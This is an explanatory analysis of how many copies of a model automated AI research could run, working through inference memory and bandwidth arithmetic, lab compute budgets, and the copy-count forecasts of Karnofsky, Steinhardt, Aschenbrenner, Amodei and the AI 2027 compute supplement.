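# How many copies of a model automated AI research would run, and how much of a lab's compute they would take

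## What counts as a copy, and how chips turn into copies

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving an AI company's models: writing code, planning test runs, reading the results and choosing what to try next. A company can run many copies of the same trained model at once, so once it automates this work, it has to decide how many copies to run and how much of its hardware to give them. Published figures for the number of copies range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

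The low figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, expected the leading AI company to run 300,000 copies for research at the start of 2027 and 600,000 at the end. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

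Much of this spread arises because the estimates count different things. Anthropic counted agents at work. Dean forecast how many streams of text a set of chips could process at once. Epoch AI took all the hardware that OpenAI used for running models, most of which was serving customers, and converted its possible output into human working days.

### Copies, replicas and human-equivalents

A copy, or agent, is one running session of a model working on its own task. A weight replica is one full set of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, loaded into the memory of one or more chips. A human-equivalent is the amount of AI output judged equal to the output of one person working normal hours, on tasks the AI can do.

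Suppose a company loads a model onto a server with eight chips, and a hundred agents, each with its own task, send their work to that server. That makes a hundred copies and one weight replica. If each agent does two days of an engineer's work in a day, the server supplies 200 human-equivalents. If each does only two hours' worth of an eight-hour day, the same hundred copies supply 25. The conversion from copies to human-equivalents depends entirely on how one measures the work, and Epoch AI's measures of a human workday range from 240,000 tokens (units of text) to several million.

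A company's count of live agents can be higher or lower than the number of text streams on its chips. An agent can start subagents that work in parallel, and it can sit idle while a program it launched is still running. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. Of those sessions, 44% contained subagents. A run with 50 live agents can put more than 50 requests on the server at once, and the number falls when the subagents finish.

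The difference between copies and replicas also matters for security. A thief needs the weights from only one replica to run the model without the company's permission. At a hundred copies per replica, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need 300 replicas, or 2,400 chips, which a company could keep in a single building. If it served millions of copies to customers around the world, the same weights would be on many more machines at more sites, and more staff could get to them. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how exposed the weights are unless you also know how many replicas serve those copies and where.

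### What happens when a model writes a token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model is called inference. *KVQuant* (2024), a paper on reducing the memory that inference needs, divides it into two phases. During prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. During generation, also called decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

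Processing each token takes about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations) per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition for each weight in use. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the blocks, so the active parameters are a fraction of the total, but the chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory.

Arithmetic is often not what holds decoding back. Before a chip can multiply by a weight it has to fetch that weight from memory, and fetching is slow. The remedy is to serve many copies together. The chips read the weights once per decoding step and use them for every copy in the batch, and the batch size is the number of copies that one replica serves at the same moment. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the batch size at which reading the weights takes exactly as long as the arithmetic:

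critical batch size = bytes per parameter × FLOP per second ÷ (2 × bytes per second)

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit (two-byte) numbers and reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory, which gives a critical batch of about 300. Up to that size, another copy adds almost no time as long as the texts are short.

Agents work with long texts, which makes a second kind of memory traffic dominant. Each copy keeps a KV cache on the chip, a working memory of the text it has processed so far (KV stands for "key" and "value", the two vectors the model stores for each token). *KVQuant* gives the cache's size per copy as 2 × layers × attention heads × head dimension × bytes per number × length of the text, so it grows in proportion to the text. Because each copy has processed different text, the chips must read each cache separately at every step, and a bigger batch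 doesn't reduce this traffic per copy.

Memory therefore limits how many copies fit on a server, and bandwidth (the rate at which chips read their memory) limits how fast they run. Four formulas follow:

- copies = replicas × batch size
- largest batch size = (memory − weight bytes) ÷ cache bytes per copy
- tokens per second for each copy = bandwidth ÷ (weight bytes + batch size × cache bytes per copy)
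- tokens per day = copies × tokens per second for each copy × 86,400

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Mistral Large 2 is a modest model by present standards, with 123 billion parameters, all of them active. Erdil puts its size at 244 gigabytes and its cache at about 360 kilobytes per token. Dean lists Nvidia's B200, a common chip in 2025 and 2026, as having 192 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Eight B200s together have 1,536 gigabytes of memory and 64 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

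The amount of text an agent has in its context varies. In Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a hardware benchmark built on real coding sessions, the average request has about 27,000 tokens of input. At that length, each copy's cache takes 9.7 gigabytes. The server has 1,292 gigabytes left after the weights are loaded, which is enough for 132 copies.

| Copies on the server | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Tokens per day |
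|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 252 | 22 million |
| 10 | 188 | 1,880 | 162 million |
| 50 | 88 | 4,380 | 379 million |
| 100 | 53 | 5,260 | 455 million |
| 132 | 42 | 5,530 | 478 million |

Going from 10 copies to 100 nearly triples the server's output but slows each copy to less than a third of its former speed. The last 32 copies add only 5% to the output, because by then the caches make up 84% of what the chips read at each step.

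The best setting for research depends on the work. A task that needs a million tokens generated in sequence takes an hour and a half with 10 copies on the server and more than five hours with 100. Work that splits into many separate pieces finishes sooner with 100. Artificial Analysis measures this tradeoff on real systems by fixing a speed of 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second for each agent and searching for the most agents a system can sustain at that speed. Dean gives a wider range for the chips he expects in 2027, from 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second to 1,000 copies at 1,350 on the same thousand chips.

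The figures in the table are upper limits. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about 75% of their advertised bandwidth, which would reduce every speed by a quarter. Chips that share a replica also have to combine their partial results four times in every layer, and Erdil estimates that each time adds a fixed delay of about 7 microseconds on H100 systems. For a model with 80 layers, that adds about 2 milliseconds per token. The delay would cut the speed of a copy running alone, which would otherwise need only 4 milliseconds per token, by about a third. With 100 copies on the server, it would cut the speed by about a tenth. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, can make generation faster. Erdil finds that it can halve the time per token at the same cost.

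The length of the text matters more than any of these. SemiAnalysis found a median input of 142,016 tokens per request in recorded sessions volunteered by Claude Code users, five times the average at Artificial Analysis. With caches of that size, the server would hold 25 copies of Mistral Large 2 instead of 132. SemiAnalysis kept only sessions with at least 20 requests, so its sample over-represents long jobs, but research agents may well have long jobs too.

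Model design can raise the number of copies again. The DeepSeek-V3 model stores a compressed version of the keys and values, and Erdil puts its cache at about 60 kilobytes per token. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) names much larger batches as the main benefit of this design. At that cache size, the server in the example would hold almost 800 copies at 27,000 tokens each. Operators can also move the caches of idle agents to ordinary server memory or disk, which SemiAnalysis reports happens in long agent sessions. An agent waiting for a program to finish then doesn't have to take up space on the chip.

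We can check the formulas against DeepSeek's own service. According to company figures reported by AiNews, it generated 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours in February 2025, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each stream, on an average of about 227 servers with eight H800 chips each. Dividing the tokens by 86,400 seconds and by 21 tokens per second gives an average of about 93,000 copies generating text at once, or around 51 per chip. These were mostly not research agents with long histories, and the speed was low. Still, fewer than 2,000 chips, older than the B200, could run some 90,000 copies of a strong model in early 2025. Outside engineers have since reached similar or higher output with DeepSeek's models. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from each server of eight H100s with inputs of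 2,000 tokens, and vLLM reports 2,200 per second from each H200, the H100's successor.

A replica can also span several servers. In the most efficient arrangement Erdil calculates for DeepSeek-V3, one replica runs across 54 H100s and serves 247 copies at 116 tokens per second.

### H100-equivalents and utilisation

Companies own many kinds of chips, so forecasters add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the compute of one H100 chip. They usually convert chips by arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts about 800,000 Google TPU chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100e. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100e, based on the electric power the company disclosed for its data centres.

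To get from H100e to tokens one needs the utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work:

tokens per second = H100e × 10^15 × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

The eight B200s in the example equal 20 H100e, since Dean rates each at 2.5 times an H100. Running 100 copies, they produce 5,260 tokens per second, a utilisation of about 6% if we ignore the extra arithmetic that long texts require. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of between 5% and 30% for inference when it counted digital workers. The estimated number of copies is proportional to utilisation, so it also varies sixfold across that range.

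H100e is also an imperfect measure for this purpose, because decoding depends heavily on memory bandwidth. In Dean's table, a B200 has 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 but only 2.2 times the bandwidth. Software and system design matter as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Scaling the number of copies with H100e alone would have underestimated that growth by more than 40%.

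### What else a lab does with its chips

Research agents compete for chips with everything else a lab does. Dean divides a leading AI company's compute into six uses and gives his best guess at the share each one takes.

| Use | What it covers | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Training the models themselves, including later rounds of reinforcement learning | 40% | 40% |
| Synthetic data | Running models to produce text for training other models | 20% | 20% |
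| Experiments | Test training runs and other trials of new ideas | 4% | 6% |
| Internal inference | Running models for the lab's own research and engineering | 1% | 4% |
| Serving customers | Chatbots and paid access for outside users | 33% | 28% |
| Monitoring | Models that check what other models read and write | 2% | 2% |

Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Inference is 31% of that total, close to Dean's 33% for customers.

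The line between training and experiments is much less clear. Epoch AI later estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took only about 10% of the company's roughly $5 billion of research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Dean's figure of 40% for training is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless he counts as training some runs that Epoch AI would count as exploration. A forecast of "experiment compute" therefore depends a good deal on where its author draws the line.

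A research agent draws on two of these budgets. The tokens it writes count as internal inference, and the test runs it launches count as experiments. The experiments can use far more compute than the inference. An agent on the server in the worked example takes up less than a tenth of one chip, but it might spend ten minutes writing a training script and then start a run that occupies 500 chips for a day.

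## The argument that a lab able to train a model can run millions of copies

Training a large model occupies many thousands of chips for months. When training ends, the lab can use the same chips to run the model. One running copy needs a tiny fraction of that computing power, so the chips can run a great many copies. Several well-known forecasts of a vast AI workforce start from this observation. To calculate the number of copies, a forecaster has to estimate how much text the freed chips can process per day and how much text a day's work takes.

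### How many tokens a training budget buys

For each token of training text, the model makes a forward pass, which is the same calculation it makes in use, and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight. The forward pass takes the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter and the backward pass about twice as much. Therefore:

- training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens
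- inference compute = 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

If a lab uses as much compute for inference as it used to train a model, the model can process three times as many tokens as it was trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because training and inference compute per token grow in the same proportion as the model gets larger.

The compute needed to train a model on 15 trillion tokens is enough for that model to generate 45 trillion tokens of output. Epoch AI's lowest figure for a human workday is 240,000 tokens, or 60 million tokens in a year of 250 workdays. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens amount to 750,000 worker-years. If a day's work takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, or 0.2 to 2 billion a year, they amount to 22,500 to 225,000 worker-years.

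A worker-year is an amount of work, so the number of workers depends on how fast the lab can use the compute budget. If the training run took 100 days, the same chips could in principle produce 45 trillion tokens every 100 days, or 164 trillion a year. At 60 million tokens per worker-year, that is the output of 2.7 million people. The chips would produce 5.2 million tokens per second, enough for about 104,000 copies running at 50 tokens per second. Each copy would work around the clock and do the work of 26 people.

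The larger the training run, the more copies of the resulting model the same compute could run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a lab makes the best use of its training compute by increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A hundred times more compute then means about ten times more parameters and ten times more training tokens. Each copy of the larger model needs about ten times as much compute to run at the same speed, so the lab could run about ten times as many copies.

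### Four published estimates

Holden Karnofsky gave an early version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He wrote that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed that the system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run, adapting both figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

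Karnofsky did not specify how much text the model would train on, but his figures imply an amount. If the system thinks at 500 tokens a minute, 10^14 FLOP per second corresponds to 6 trillion active parameters, and 10^30 FLOP would train a model of that size on 28 quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, which is some 670 trillion tokens. Training the model would therefore take about 40 times as much data as the text of the web provides, and a lab would have to get nearly all of it from other kinds of data or from the model's own practice.

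In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated that the compute used to train GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, could generate 900 billion tokens at 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP each. He estimated that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that speed, one person thinking nonstop would take 3,400 years to produce as many tokens. An eight-hour workday would produce 240,000 tokens, the same as in the example above, so the total is about 15,000 worker-years.

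Steinhardt expected a training run in 2030 to be 33,000 times larger than GPT-3's. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, and he multiplied that by four because GPT-3 was four times too large for its training budget. This gives 2.5 million years of work. He then reduced the factor of 180 to about 100, since labs may run short of good text, and settled on 1.8 million years, with a middle 50% range of 400,000 to 10 million. His stated factors multiply to 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with that range.

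A shortage of text could also raise the ratio. Steinhardt considers a lab that has its model write 32 solutions to each problem and trains on five of them. Each training token then takes as much compute as 8.4 forward passes instead of three, so the compute used for training could generate 8.4 tokens of output for every token of training text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, has a similar effect.

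Steinhardt also says that at five times human speed, the copies could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. The lab would then have to use as much compute in 2.4 months as it used for the whole training run, so either training took no longer than that or the lab would need more chips. Elsewhere he allows the training run to last up to 1.2 years, which gives 1.5 million copies at human speed. He thought Karnofsky's estimate somewhat high, though he cited it as 100 million copies instead of 300 million. For a training run of 10^30 FLOP, his own scaling would give about 18 million copies.

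Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, estimated 100 million human-equivalents from chip numbers and token prices rather than from training compute. In "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he supposed that by 2027 there would be fleets equal to tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, at about a dollar per chip-hour. GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar, the price of one chip-hour, bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match about 170 million people thinking day and night. He rounded this to 200 million and halved it to leave chips for experiments.

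His fleet of 30 million A100s equals about 9 million H100e, more than five times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has. His argument also requires the cost per token to stay flat while models improve. He pointed out that GPT-4 cost less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the cost. He argued that better algorithms could cancel the rise in inference cost that the Chinchilla law predicts.

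Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the least detail. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He said the number of instances matched projected cluster sizes for about 2027. He repeated the figures for instances and speed in *The Adolescence of Technology*. On speed, he noted that a model writes a page in perhaps 20 seconds. At 500 words a page, that is 33 tokens per second, which is about 30 times as fast as a person types but only four times as fast as Steinhardt's figure for thought.

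The figure of "millions" is roughly right for a 2027 training run if the compute used in such runs keeps growing about fourfold a year. A run that year would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP and, under the Chinchilla scaling law, 115 trillion training tokens. If the run took 100 days, the same chips could run 1.2 million instances of the model at 33 tokens per second each, provided the chips ran as efficiently as in training.

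The table converts all four estimates to workers who get through 60 million tokens a year. Karnofsky gives no token count, so his row adjusts only for hours, since a copy runs 8,760 hours a year and a person works about 2,000.

| Forecast | Published figure | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | About 300 million copies for a year | 1.4 billion worker-years |
| Steinhardt | 1.8 million years of work | 7.9 million worker-years |
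| Aschenbrenner | 100 million human-equivalents | 73 million workers |
| Amodei | Millions of instances | 18 million workers per million instances at 33 tokens per second |

### Trading copies for speed

Forecasters often add that a lab could run fewer copies at much higher speeds. Steinhardt estimates that by spreading the model over more chips, a lab can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, the lab would replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast, and total output would fall by a factor of five.

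Aschenbrenner used this rule to go from 100 million researchers to 1 million at about 100 times human speed. But he started from copies that run at five times human speed, so 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies. Dividing those by 125 leaves 160,000 copies, each at 125 times human speed, with a combined output of 20 million human-equivalents.

Steinhardt's rule may be optimistic. Dean's figures for the chips he expects in 2027 imply that running a model 30 times faster would reduce the number of copies by a factor of 440, compared with about 160 under Steinhardt's rule. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* found Google's PaLM model much slower than Steinhardt's analysis suggests, and gave typical speeds at the time as 30 to 40 tokens per second.

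### Why inference yields fewer tokens than training compute suggests

The threefold ratio assumes that chips work as efficiently in inference as in training. They are usually less efficient in inference, because memory traffic slows decoding far more than it slows training, which processes long stretches of text in parallel.

Suppose training runs the chips at 40% of their peak arithmetic rate. If inference runs them at 5% to 30%, the range Epoch AI assumed when it counted digital workers, the chips produce between an eighth and three quarters of the tokens calculated from the ratio. The estimate in the example falls from 2.7 million human-equivalents to between 340,000 and 2 million.

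Long inputs can reduce the output much further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how many tokens the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with 32 billion active parameters. Epoch AI fitted its throughput model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit and 30% of their advertised memory bandwidth when memory was the limit, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

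The last column below applies the utilisation formula to Epoch AI's results, counting only the tokens the model writes and measuring against peak 16-bit speed.

| Tokens read for each 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 15% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 4.5% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 0.4% |

The 2.7 million human-equivalents would fall to about 300,000 if the model read 25,000 tokens for each 1,000 it wrote, and to about 26,000 if it read 128,000. The estimate of 26,000 is too low for most agents because Epoch AI assumes that the model reads the whole input again with every request. An agent can keep its cache between requests and read only what is new.

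Processing input still uses much of the budget. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, more than the 45 trillion that the training budget in the example would cover. Most of those tokens were probably input, and caching reduces the compute needed to process much of it. If there were 25 input tokens for each output token, as Epoch AI assumes, each employee's share was about 1 million output tokens a day, four times the 240,000 in the example.

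The same results make Aschenbrenner's estimate look less excessive. His prices imply 9 tokens per second from each A100. At the longest inputs, Epoch AI's fleet produces about 147 tokens per second per chip. Each of these chips is equivalent to roughly eight A100s, so the fleet produces about 18 tokens per second per A100, twice Aschenbrenner's figure. Shorter inputs yield far more. His fleet size and the low number of tokens he allows per worker are weaker parts of his estimate than his cost per token.

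A lab can also use more chips than its last training run did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs took only about 10% of its research compute in 2024, which suggests that a lab has much other hardware it could use. Steinhardt thought a lab could run ten times as many copies by acquiring more compute if it had strong reasons to. If AI workers earned more than they cost to run, the lab could buy that hardware with their earnings, though rival labs would be bidding for the same chips.

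### Five methods applied to the same year

Forecasters also disagree about how much compute it will take to run a model as training runs grow. The table shows how much this matters by applying five methods to a hypothetical lab that trains a model in 2030 with 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, so its chips deliver 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per second. It assumes 60 million tokens per worker-year. The fourth method instead starts from the 100 million H100e that Epoch AI thought manufacturers could supply for training by 2030.

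| Assumption about running costs | Human-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 55,000 |
| A copy needs as much computation as a human brain, taken as 10^15 FLOP per second | 100 million |
| Cost per token rises with the square root of training compute, under the Chinchilla law | 150 million |
| Each H100e produces 2.56 tokens per second, a hundredth of its estimated speed with GPT-4 | 135 million |
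| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 35 billion |

The first method gives so few workers because it holds the ratio of training compute to inference compute constant. That ratio is three times the number of training tokens, so the lab would have to train its 2030 model on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3 and use all the additional compute for more parameters. No lab would do this, because it would waste most of the compute.

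The last method has the opposite problem. If reports that GPT-4 uses about 176 billion parameters per token are right, a model that takes the same compute to run would need 190 quadrillion training tokens to use 2 × 10^29 FLOP in training, nearly 300 times the text of the web. Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed to generate a token, as Aschenbrenner argues, but they also reduce the compute needed for training. If an advance cuts both tenfold, a lab can reach a given level of ability with a tenth of the training compute. The chips from that smaller run can host the same number of copies as the chips from the larger run could have before, so the lab gets the same number of copies sooner.

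The three methods in the middle agree to within a factor of 1.5, but they are less independent than they look. The fourth row's hundredfold reduction in chip speed comes from the Chinchilla law, which the third row also uses. The brain estimate is independent of that law but very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP per second would change the result in the brain row to a billion workers.

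### If the first expert-level models are expensive to run

Each of these methods also assumes that the model can do a person's work with a fixed amount of text or computation. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, labs have improved results on hard problems by letting models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as the 60 million a year in the table, the 150 million human-equivalents fall to 15 million, and if it needs a thousand times as many, they fall to 150,000. Aschenbrenner said his figure of 100 tokens a minute already allowed for models using more tokens, but that figure is a rough guess at the pace of a person's inner monologue.

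More inference can partly substitute for more training. A lab's model may therefore match top human experts early, after a smaller training run, by using a great deal of computation per task. The lab could then run only a few expert-level copies at first, even if its chips could run millions of copies that used little computation per task.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If that spending triples every year, it will reach about $15 million an hour after three years. Suppose a human expert costs $300 an hour and the first AI that can replace one costs ten times as much. The lab could then run about 5,000 copies at once. Each would work day and night, about four times a person's hours, so together they would do the work of roughly 20,000 people. Running them would take the lab's entire compute budget, leaving nothing for training, experiments or customers.

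The main reply is that this scarcity would be brief, because the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. About 18 months after training GPT-4, OpenAI had GPT-4o mini, which was roughly as capable as the original GPT-4 and about 100 times cheaper. That is a fall of about 20-fold a year. At that rate, the 20,000 human-equivalents would become 400,000 after one year and 8 million after two. If AI researchers sped up progress to 50-fold a year, there would be a million after one year.

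However, GPT-4o mini is a favourable example, and the reply depends on similar gains from better models and software. New hardware alone would take much longer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would take more than three years to go from 20,000 human-equivalents to a million.

Even a short period of scarcity would affect what a lab does. It could run many weaker copies that use less computation per task, and use more computation only for problems that need it. It might then have hundreds of thousands of agents writing code and only a few thousand working at the level of its best researchers. Once expert-level copies needed little enough computation for the lab to run millions of them, the same hardware could also run a smaller number of systems well beyond any human expert.

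## The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean starts from the chips an AI company is likely to have and the share of them it would give to research agents, whereas the estimates in the previous section start from the compute used to train a model. He wrote his forecast in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. According to the scenario's *Research* page, OpenBrain has "hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants" by that year. Dean's forecast gives enough detail to reconstruct that figure step by step.

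### From the world's chips to the agents' share

Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, about 2.25-fold a year. He multiplied two yearly trends, a 1.35-fold increase in the speed of chips of a given size and a 1.65-fold increase in the number made. He thought high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, would limit production. He did not expect a shortage of processors before 2028, because AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023.

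He then projected that the leading company's share of that stock would grow from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027, using OpenAI as his example. He expected the company to use 6% of its compute to run research agents. He kept that figure low because he expected the agents to run short of compute for experiments.

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
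| Company's compute (H100e) | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| Compute for running research agents (H100e) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| In-house inference chips | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
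| Speed-up of AI research | 4x | 10x | 50x | 2,000x |

The number of copies only doubles over the year, while the expected research speed-up grows 500-fold. In the scenario, nearly all of that gain comes from the agents becoming more capable. The model shrinks because the agents find ways to get more capability from fewer parameters.

Dean labels each part of the supplement by how much evidence he had. He calls the forecasts of chip production and of who will have the chips "uncertain but informed", and gives the calculation of copies and speeds the same label. He calls the division of the company's compute, which includes the 6%, "a best guess not an informed forecast". At a given speed, the number of copies is proportional to that share, so the company would run 100,000 copies in the first quarter at 2% and a million at 20%. He also warns that the copy counts depend far more on the scenario's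 rapid progress than the chip forecasts do.

### The chip and the worked example

Dean assumed that by 2027 the leading company would use AI to design its own inference chip, and that most of its agents would run on this chip rather than on Nvidia's. The chip would have 60 times the processor area of an H100, with 360 stacks of memory mounted directly on top. It would have 100 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 200 times its memory bandwidth (720 terabytes per second), and would cost about $600,000.

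He gives the chip 17.8 terabytes of memory, but a footnote puts each of its 360 stacks at 24 gigabytes, which would total only 8.6 terabytes. He probably meant the larger total. His entry for a future Nvidia chip, the R300 Ultra, implies 64 gigabytes for a stack of 16 layers. At that capacity per layer, the 12-layer stacks he specifies for the in-house chip would hold 48 gigabytes each, or 17.3 terabytes in all.

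To estimate the model's size, Dean assumed a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP by early 2027, a thousand times GPT-4's. He multiplied an estimate of 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000, the same rule Steinhardt used. That gives 6.3 trillion parameters, but Dean wrote 10 trillion. If anything, the error makes his estimate of the number of copies too low.

His example puts one replica of the 10-trillion-parameter model on each of 1,000 chips, with every number stored in 4 bits, or half a byte:

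- weights = 10 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 5 terabytes
- memory for caches = 17.8 − 5 − 1.8 (set aside for other purposes) = 11 terabytes
- batch = 440 copies per chip, so 440,000 copies on 1,000 chips
- speed = 720 ÷ (5 + 11) = 45 tokens per second for each copy

The batch size doesn't follow from the dimensions in his main text, which are 250 layers, a width of 50,000 numbers and 20,000 tokens of text per copy. The cache formula gives 2 × 250 × 50,000 × 0.5 × 20,000 bytes, or 250 gigabytes per copy, so only 44 copies' caches fit into 11 terabytes.

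The missing factor of ten is in a footnote, where Dean multiplies the cache by 0.1 to account for grouped-query attention, a design in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values. This reduces the cache to 25 gigabytes per copy and raises the batch size to 440. The assumption is reasonable, even cautious, because it leaves a cache of 1.25 megabytes per token, more than three times the size of Mistral Large 2's and about 20 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

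Dean also works out the fastest practical setting. He spreads each replica over ten chips and has it serve only ten copies, so 1,000 chips run 100 replicas and 1,000 copies. The ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes per second, and each step requires reading 5 terabytes of weights and 0.25 terabytes of caches. Each copy would write about 1,350 tokens per second.

The speed of 1,350 tokens per second is much harder to believe than the slow setting's 45. Dean assumed that the links between the ten chips would cause no bottleneck. On H100 systems, Erdil's estimate of the delay would come to 7 milliseconds per token for a model with 250 layers. At 1,350 tokens per second, each token takes 0.74 milliseconds, so adding Erdil's delay would slow each copy to about 130 tokens per second. To reach even half of the forecast speed, engineers would have to cut the delay to about a tenth of its H100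 level.

### Rebuilding the quarterly figures

Between these two extremes, Dean assumed a roughly even preference for more copies and faster ones. He doesn't show how he turned that preference into the quarterly figures, but an arrangement of 1,000 replicas reproduces them closely. In the first quarter, each replica would span four chips and serve 300 copies. The four chips would read 5 terabytes of weights and 7.5 terabytes of caches at each step. Together they read 2,880 terabytes per second, which gives each copy 230 tokens per second.

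The table repeats the calculation for the other quarters, with smaller weights as the model shrinks but the same 25-gigabyte cache for each copy. The last column compares the arithmetic required for the forecast output with the chips' peak capacity, assuming they calculate four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

| | Chips per replica | Copies per replica | Terabytes read per step | Calculated speed | Forecast speed | Arithmetic required |
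|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 4 | 300 | 12.5 | 230 | 230 | 86% of peak |
| Q2 | 6 | 400 | 15 | 288 | 290 | 97% of peak |
| Q3 | 8 | 500 | 15 | 384 | 360 | 56% of peak |
| Q4 | 10 | 600 | 16 | 450 | 430 | 26% of peak |

The match suggests that Dean used 4-bit numbers throughout, although his quarterly table labels the model sizes as 8-bit. With 8-bit numbers, the weights and caches would double in size and every speed would halve.

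The figures for the first half of 2027 also require more arithmetic than the chips could deliver. Dean calculated speeds from bandwidth alone. But he assumed an in-house chip with twice the H100's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed, and on such a chip arithmetic becomes the limit when hundreds of copies run in a batch. In the first quarter, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second write 69 million tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, that takes 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, more than 80% of the chips' 4-bit peak of 1.6 × 10^21. In Epoch AI's fit to benchmark runs, chips reached 65% of their peak.

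Dean mentions a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion in total as an example of one that costs about as much to run as his 10-trillion-parameter model. It would need a quarter of the arithmetic, but its weights would take up 10 terabytes. The four-chip replica would then read 17.5 terabytes per step, and each copy would generate 165 tokens per second.

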